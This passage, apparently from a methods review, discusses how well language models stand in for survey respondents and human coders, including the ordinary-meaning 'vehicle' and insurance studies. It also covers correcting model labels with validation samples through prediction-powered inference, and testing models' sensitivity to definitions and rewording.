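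Zhou and colleagues' advice to hide a study's purpose may be compatible with Gui and Toubia's advice to reveal its design, because Gui and Toubia asked the model to predict what customers would do and told it that the customers were blind to the design. A model making this kind of forecast can take the design into account while treating the customers as unaware of it. This separation is harder to maintain when the model plays the participant itself, so there is more reason to hide the purpose. Revealing the design carries some risk even in a forecast, because the model might predict the result that researchers usually hope for.

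The political scientist could measure both problems. She could reverse the answer order and, in different runs, tell the model that she expects the populist speech to raise support, that she expects it to lower support, or nothing about her expectations. If the effect followed the stated hypothesis, she would know that the answers are easily swayed, but not that the model had guessed a hypothesis when she gave none. She could also read the model's reasoning, as *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) does with simulated participants to check whether they interpret a question as the researcher intended. Her reading would catch an agent that cites Heider, but not one influenced by something it doesn't mention.

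Simulations often get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, found this when they repeated a survey experiment on how accurate people judge information to be. Gui and Toubia cite a larger comparison by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 US studies, in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 but were systematically too large. Models could produce this pattern by guessing the hypotheses, or through a general tendency to exaggerate like the one Mühlenbernd found in ratings of speakers.

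### What ordinary people mean by "vehicle"

US judges often interpret a legal text by asking how ordinary speakers would understand it. In a dispute over whether an insurance policy for "landscaping" covered installing a trampoline, Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models what the word ordinarily means. Here too, the models stood in for survey respondents, whose answers would be the most direct evidence.

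Kruse (2026), in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, reproduced a survey by Kevin Tobia in which 2,835 people judged whether 25 objects, such as a bicycle or a toy car, were vehicles. According to the 2025 discussion paper, Kruse generated 2,835 profiles with ten traits each, including age, education and vehicle ownership, and put similar profiles into groups of 25. For each group and object, GPT-4o predicted how many people would say yes, choosing from seven ranges between "(almost) none" and "(almost) all". Kruse repeated this 50 times and found no significant difference from the survey ($p = 0.915$).

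That *p*-value is weaker evidence than it looks. The test appears to compare the two sets of 25 percentages without matching them by object, so the result would be the same if the model's figures for an ambulance and a pair of crutches were swapped. With so few values, the test can also detect only large differences. Kruse's object-by-object chart is stronger evidence because it shows a close match for nearly every object.

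Tobia's results may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. Kruse argues that this can't fully explain the match, because earlier researchers who asked GPT directly for the overall percentages got a worse match. But a more elaborate prompt might also draw out memorized results better, so a new survey on a different word would be a better test.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They gave 15 models 138 scenarios and asked whether an insurance policy covered a loss, given how ordinary speakers would understand a key word. Each question had nine wordings. For example, one offered the choice "yes or no", another offered "no or yes", and another asked whether the model disagreed that the person was covered. Only 9 of the 2,070 pairs of model and scenario produced the same judgement under all nine wordings.

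| | Kruse | Purushothama and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How many people in this group would say yes? | Is this person covered? |
| Material | 25 objects, one word | 138 insurance scenarios |
| Wording | One fixed prompt | Nine versions |
| Models | GPT-4o | 15, mostly with little or no tuning |
| Answer | Average of many predictions | Probabilities of the answer words |

The two studies are compatible because Kruse tested whether one carefully designed prompt could predict one survey, while Purushothama and colleagues tested whether a model's own judgement stayed the same when the prompt was reworded. Kruse's program fixes the prompt so that lawyers can't try different wordings until they get the answer they want. This makes the results repeatable, but it doesn't show that another reasonable prompt would give the same answer.

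The figure of 9 in 2,070 makes the stronger models look worse than they were. GPT-4 gave the same judgement under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. One of the wordings combines "disagree" with "not", which people also find difficult. The human participants didn't receive the nine versions. Purushothama and colleagues chose mostly models with little or no tuning after their initial training on text, to test the argument that a vast amount of training text is enough to teach a model ordinary meaning. Their results are good evidence against that argument but weaker evidence about current chatbots. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, warn against treating one model's failure on one prompt as a failure of language models in general.

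Even with the best wording, GPT-4's probabilities accounted for only 60% of the variation in how many people thought the loss was covered. With a cut-off chosen to fit the human answers, they matched the majority in 83% of scenarios. Always answering "covered" would have matched it in 61%. Purushothama and colleagues also describe a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues with GPT-5. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its judgements stayed fairly stable when the question was reworded, but they didn't correlate well with people's. A judge who tested it only by rephrasing the question would have seen consistent answers and no sign that ordinary speakers disagreed with them.

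## Checking and correcting a model's measurements

Social scientists who use a model to label texts can also have people label some of them, measure the model's error, and adjust the result. They can do this without settling whether the model understood the question.

### What researchers check now

*Validating LLMs in social science*, from July 2026, searched eight leading journals for papers that prompted a language model to measure a social concept. It found 27 among 2,143 papers published in five of the journals between 2022 and September 2025. The other three journals, all in sociology, had none. The 27 papers contained 50 measurement tasks. The model labelled or coded data in 47 of these tasks and simulated survey respondents in the other three.

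Researchers reported some kind of check for 42 of the 50 tasks (84%), but for 28 of those 42 they used only one kind of evidence. Usually they compared the model's output with another measure of the same concept. In 30 tasks that measure came from people, though some of the human samples were tiny, such as 50 posts out of 68,000. In 16 tasks they compared it with the output of other software, sometimes an off-the-shelf tool that nobody had validated for the task.

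For 29 tasks, the researchers named the concept with only a word or short phrase. In one, they asked whether a post was "offensive" without defining the word. They gave detailed instructions on what to include and exclude for only four tasks. A short prompt can still work if the researcher checks the labels against a definition written elsewhere. These are early papers, and 13 of the 27 come from one journal, so the percentages could change quickly.

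### Why high accuracy isn't enough

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) describes a researcher who trusts a method of labelling texts, such as careful reading by experts, but can't afford to use it on all of them, so she uses a model's labels instead. Whatever she is studying, her estimate is guaranteed to match the one from expert labels only if the model reproduces those labels on every text. A high accuracy score doesn't help much, because it doesn't show where the errors are.

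Suppose the political scientist compares equal numbers of government and opposition speeches. People would mark 24% of each group as populist. The model's labels match theirs on every government speech, but it marks another 14% of the opposition speeches as populist. It labels 93% of all the speeches correctly but shows a 14-point difference between the groups that doesn't exist. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

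If a model's errors matter this much, the choice of model and prompt should matter too. Ludwig and colleagues had five models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for a company, using nine prompts each, and related the labels to the company's share returns. For ten-day returns, the coefficient on good news ranged from −1.58 to 1.19 across the middle 90% of model and prompt combinations. A researcher could therefore have found that good news precedes either gains or losses, depending on the model and prompt.

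This example probably overstates the problem. The regressions also included the model's rating of how big the news was, and let the effect of the label depend on that rating, so the coefficient describes a headline with a rating of zero, which is not typical. In a second test, on the topics of bills in the US Congress, the estimates varied in size but mostly kept their sign. Depending on the model and prompt, Democratic sponsors were between 0.3 and 1.6 percentage points more likely to have written a health bill. Of the 15 relationships tested, only one clearly changed sign within the middle 90% of estimates.

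### Correcting an average

The remedy is a validation sample, a random subset of the texts that people label as well as the model. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_j - f(X_j)\bigr).$$

The first term is the average of the model's labels over the $N$ texts that only the model has labelled. The second is the average of the human label $Y$ minus the model's label $f(X)$ over the $n$ texts that have both. If the model marks too many speeches as populist, the second term is negative and lowers the estimate.

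Say the model marks 30% of 10,000 speeches as populist. The political scientist draws 500 further speeches at random from the same collection and has people label them. People mark 24% of the 500 and the model marks 31%. The model alone marks 50 of them and people alone mark 15, so the average difference is (15 − 50)/500, or −7 points. The corrected estimate is 30 − 7 = 23%.

Its standard error has one part from each term. The human-minus-model difference is −1 for 50 speeches, +1 for 15 and 0 for the rest, which gives it a variance of 0.13 − 0.07² ≈ 0.125. The model's labels on the large set have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. So

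$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.125}{500} + \frac{0.21}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.016.$$

That is 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the 500 human labels alone. She would need about 670 human labels to get the same precision without the model. The gain is modest because the model disagrees with people fairly often, and these disagreements account for nearly all the remaining uncertainty.

With a worse model, the correction can do more harm than good. If the model and the coders had disagreed on 120 of the 500 speeches, 60 in each direction, the standard error would have been 2.2 points, and she would have done better to ignore the model. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the model's labels a weight $\lambda$:

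$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

Here $\bar Y_n$ is the average human label, and $\bar f_N$ and $\bar f_n$ are the model's averages on the large and small sets. A weight of 0 removes the model's averages, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. In the populism example, the best weight is about 0.6.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels on 10,000 speeches | 30% | 0.5 points |
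| Human labels on 500 speeches | 24% | 1.9 points |
| Corrected estimate | 23% | 1.6 points |
| Corrected estimate with a weight of 0.6 | 23.4% | 1.4 points |

The model's own estimate has by far the smallest standard error but is probably the furthest from the truth. Adding more speeches would shrink the standard error further without bringing the estimate any closer to what people would say.

### Correcting a comparison

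To compare the government and opposition speeches, she has to estimate the model's error separately for each group. Correcting only the overall average would subtract 7 points from both groups and leave the false 14-point gap unchanged. Ludwig and colleagues do the equivalent for regressions. They regress the model's errors in the validation sample on the variables of interest, then subtract the resulting coefficients from those estimated with the model's labels.

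Egami and colleagues call their version design-based supervised learning. It replaces each label with

$$\tilde Y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat g_i),$$

where $\hat g_i$ is a prediction based on the model's label and other information about the text, $R_i$ is 1 if people labelled the text and 0 if they didn't, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the text had of being picked for human labelling. Dividing by $\pi_i$ makes each checked text stand in for the unchecked ones. This lets a researcher check more texts of a kind that she expects to be difficult, as long as she knows each text's chance of selection and none has a chance of zero. The new values can look absurd one by one. If a speech had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, the prediction was 1 and people said 0, its value is 1 − 20 = −19. They are only useful in averages and regressions.

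Ludwig and colleagues tested their correction on the bills, whose topics trained annotators had already labelled. In each of 1,000 simulations per combination of regression, model and prompt, they drew 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for 250. For a typical combination with GPT-5-nano, the 95% interval contained the right value in 78% of simulations without the correction and 93% with it. The corrected estimates were also always more precise on average than estimates from the human labels alone. Results were similar with only 125 human labels. But the topic of a bill is easy to agree on, and the annotators had trained for an academic quarter. A sample of that size may not be enough for a concept like populism.

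The correction also reduces the temptation to try prompts until one gives a welcome result. With a validation sample, every prompt leads to an estimate of the same quantity, which is what people would have found by labelling everything. The estimates are consistent, meaning they approach this quantity as the samples grow, and a poor prompt mainly makes them less precise.

Ludwig and colleagues suggest also using the validation sample to choose the best prompt, but the guarantee for prediction-powered inference assumes that the model's labelling rule doesn't depend on the human labels. If she rewrites her prompt many times until it fits her 500 speeches, the model will label those more accurately than the rest. It is safer to develop the prompt on a separate set of speeches.

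She also can't replace her own sample with a well-known dataset, because a model may do better on texts it saw in training than on the ones she wants to measure. When Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 bill descriptions, it completed 344 of them word for word, so it had probably seen those 344 in training.

### What the correction can't repair

All of these methods move the estimate towards the human labels, so they are only as good as those labels. If the political scientist's coders use "populist" in the journalists' sense rather than hers, the corrected 23% is a good estimate of the share of speeches that fit the journalists' sense, and she can't detect the mismatch from the standard error.

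Chew and Williams (2026) address part of this problem in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. In their method, ordinary coders label a sample of the texts, and an expert decides the correct label for a random part of that sample. The expert's decisions are used to correct the coders' labels, which are then used to correct the model's. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17% compared with using the expert's decisions alone. They state explicitly that the target is whatever label the expert procedure would assign. Treating that label as a measure of the construct requires a further assumption, which no formula can test.

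People may not share a standard for some concepts. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) estimates results separately for different demographic groups, and assigns more of the human labelling to groups whose labels the model is likely to get wrong. This works if a researcher wants to know, for instance, what each group thinks is offensive, but it doesn't help her decide which group's view should define the concept.

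She could instead define the concept as whatever a particular model outputs. The model would then be right by definition, but Ludwig and colleagues point out that she would have to decide what to do when the next model gives different outputs. If 60% of models and prompts showed a positive relationship and 40% a negative one, it would be hard to say what she had learned. They recommend comparing the model's labels with experts' labels to work out what the concept should mean. That seems right, since any differences would at least show her which cases the definition has to settle.

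Simulated survey respondents need the same correction. If real people have answered some of the questions, researchers can measure how far off the simulated answers are, and then use the simulation to make a small survey more precise. If nobody has answered a question, they could use the error from a similar question, but only by assuming that the model makes the same mistake on both. They can't check that assumption for people who can no longer answer, such as voters in 1950.

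The correction also doesn't change the individual labels. In the 500 speeches, people disagreed with 50 of the 155 that the model marked as populist. At that rate, about 970 of the 3,000 it marked in the large set would also be wrong, and the corrected average doesn't show which. Anyone who needs the individual labels has more reason to care about what the model takes "populist" to mean.

### Asking the model for the definition

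Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) combined three checks on meaning in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 25 published definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech. The models labelled each text as included, excluded or impossible to decide from the information given.

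Before any labelling, the researchers showed the models each definition and asked what it required. The models correctly answered 48 or 49 of 50 questions on the definitions of protest and assassination. This check takes little effort and can catch a definition that the model misreads or that the researcher has left ambiguous, like "the regime" in Gara's study.

Putting a definition in the prompt doesn't show that the model applies it when labeling. One model was given two definitions of assassination that differed only in that the stricter one required the target to die. Any text that meets the stricter definition must also meet the looser one, but the model left out 4.5 to 9.6% of the texts under the looser definition that it included under the stricter one. If the prompt contains no definition, asking the model which one it used gives even weaker evidence, because the model may produce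 a sensible definition that had no effect on its labels.

### Rewording the prompt

For the second check, Mamaev and colleagues reworded some of the definitions without changing what they required. The share of labels that changed, which they call the paraphrase floor, ranged from 1.4% to 22.2%. A high share means that individual labels depend on phrasing that should make no difference. The model could still be consistently using the wrong meaning even when the share is low.

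Running the identical prompt twice is also useful, because it shows how often the labels change without any rewording. Claude Sonnet 5 changed 12.2% of a small sample of its assassination labels when it received the same prompt again, and 12.1% when the wording changed. The rewording may therefore have had no effect of its own, and a researcher who hadn't repeated the prompt would have attributed what looks like random variation to the new wording.

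### Using cases that separate two meanings

The third check has the model label the same texts under rival definitions of the same concept. In one text, about a dozen people gather outside a high school to ask a school board member to resign. One definition of protest requires at least three participants and another at least 50. All three models counted the event as a protest under the first definition but not under the second, and gave the minimum of 50 as the reason. The table shows the percentage of labels that changed with a rival definition, followed by the percentage that changed with a rewording.

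| Concept | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5 / 5.6 | 44.1 / 8.7 | 47.1 / 12.0 |
| Assassination | 53.7 / 11.7 | 40.3 / 15.2 | 48.6 / 12.1 |
| Terrorism | 41.1 / 13.8 | 22.1 / 10.9 | 38.8 / 13.9 |
| Hate speech | 3.4 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9 / 7.6 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 21.0 / 11.8 |
| Fake news | 17.2 / 9.7 | 14.3 / 4.9 | 61.0 / 22.2 |

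The rival definition always changed more labels than the rewording did. This is good evidence that the definitions affected the labels, and better evidence than scores that bunch together after an explanation. But the size of the change means little by itself. The figures for hate speech are low partly because the models included at most 3.3% of those texts under any definition, so few texts could receive different labels under different definitions. The figure for fake news is 61%, but Claude Sonnet 5 was not judging those texts one by one. It gave nearly every text the same label under most of the prompts, and changing the prompt often changed the label for all of them.

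A change in the labels also doesn't mean that the new labels are correct, and Mamaev and colleagues had no human labels to compare them with. To find out whether a model follows her own definition, the political scientist needs cases for which she knows the correct label under each meaning.

A random sample may contain very few speeches on which the two definitions differ. If her sense of "populist" and the journalists' differ on only 5% of speeches, a model that always follows the journalists will agree with careful coders 95% of the time. She could pick 20 speeches that promise tax cuts without attacking an elite, and 20 that calmly set the people against a corrupt elite without promising anything. A model that uses her definition should mark only the second 20 as populist. This is an easier test than swapping the names of categories, because both senses are in common use.

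The 50 speeches that only the model marked are a good place to look for such cases. If 40 of them are about tax cuts, she has probably found the problem. She shouldn't add hand-picked speeches to the validation sample, though, because their chance of selection is unknown and they would distort the correction.

Argyle and colleagues suggest four reasons why a model might fail. The task may be too hard for any current model, or only for this one. The training that makes a model helpful and harmless may be interfering, or the prompt may not be drawing on an ability the model has. If the model fails, she can try a fuller definition and then a different model. If neither helps, she can still report the corrected average for the whole collection, but she shouldn't use the label on any single speech.
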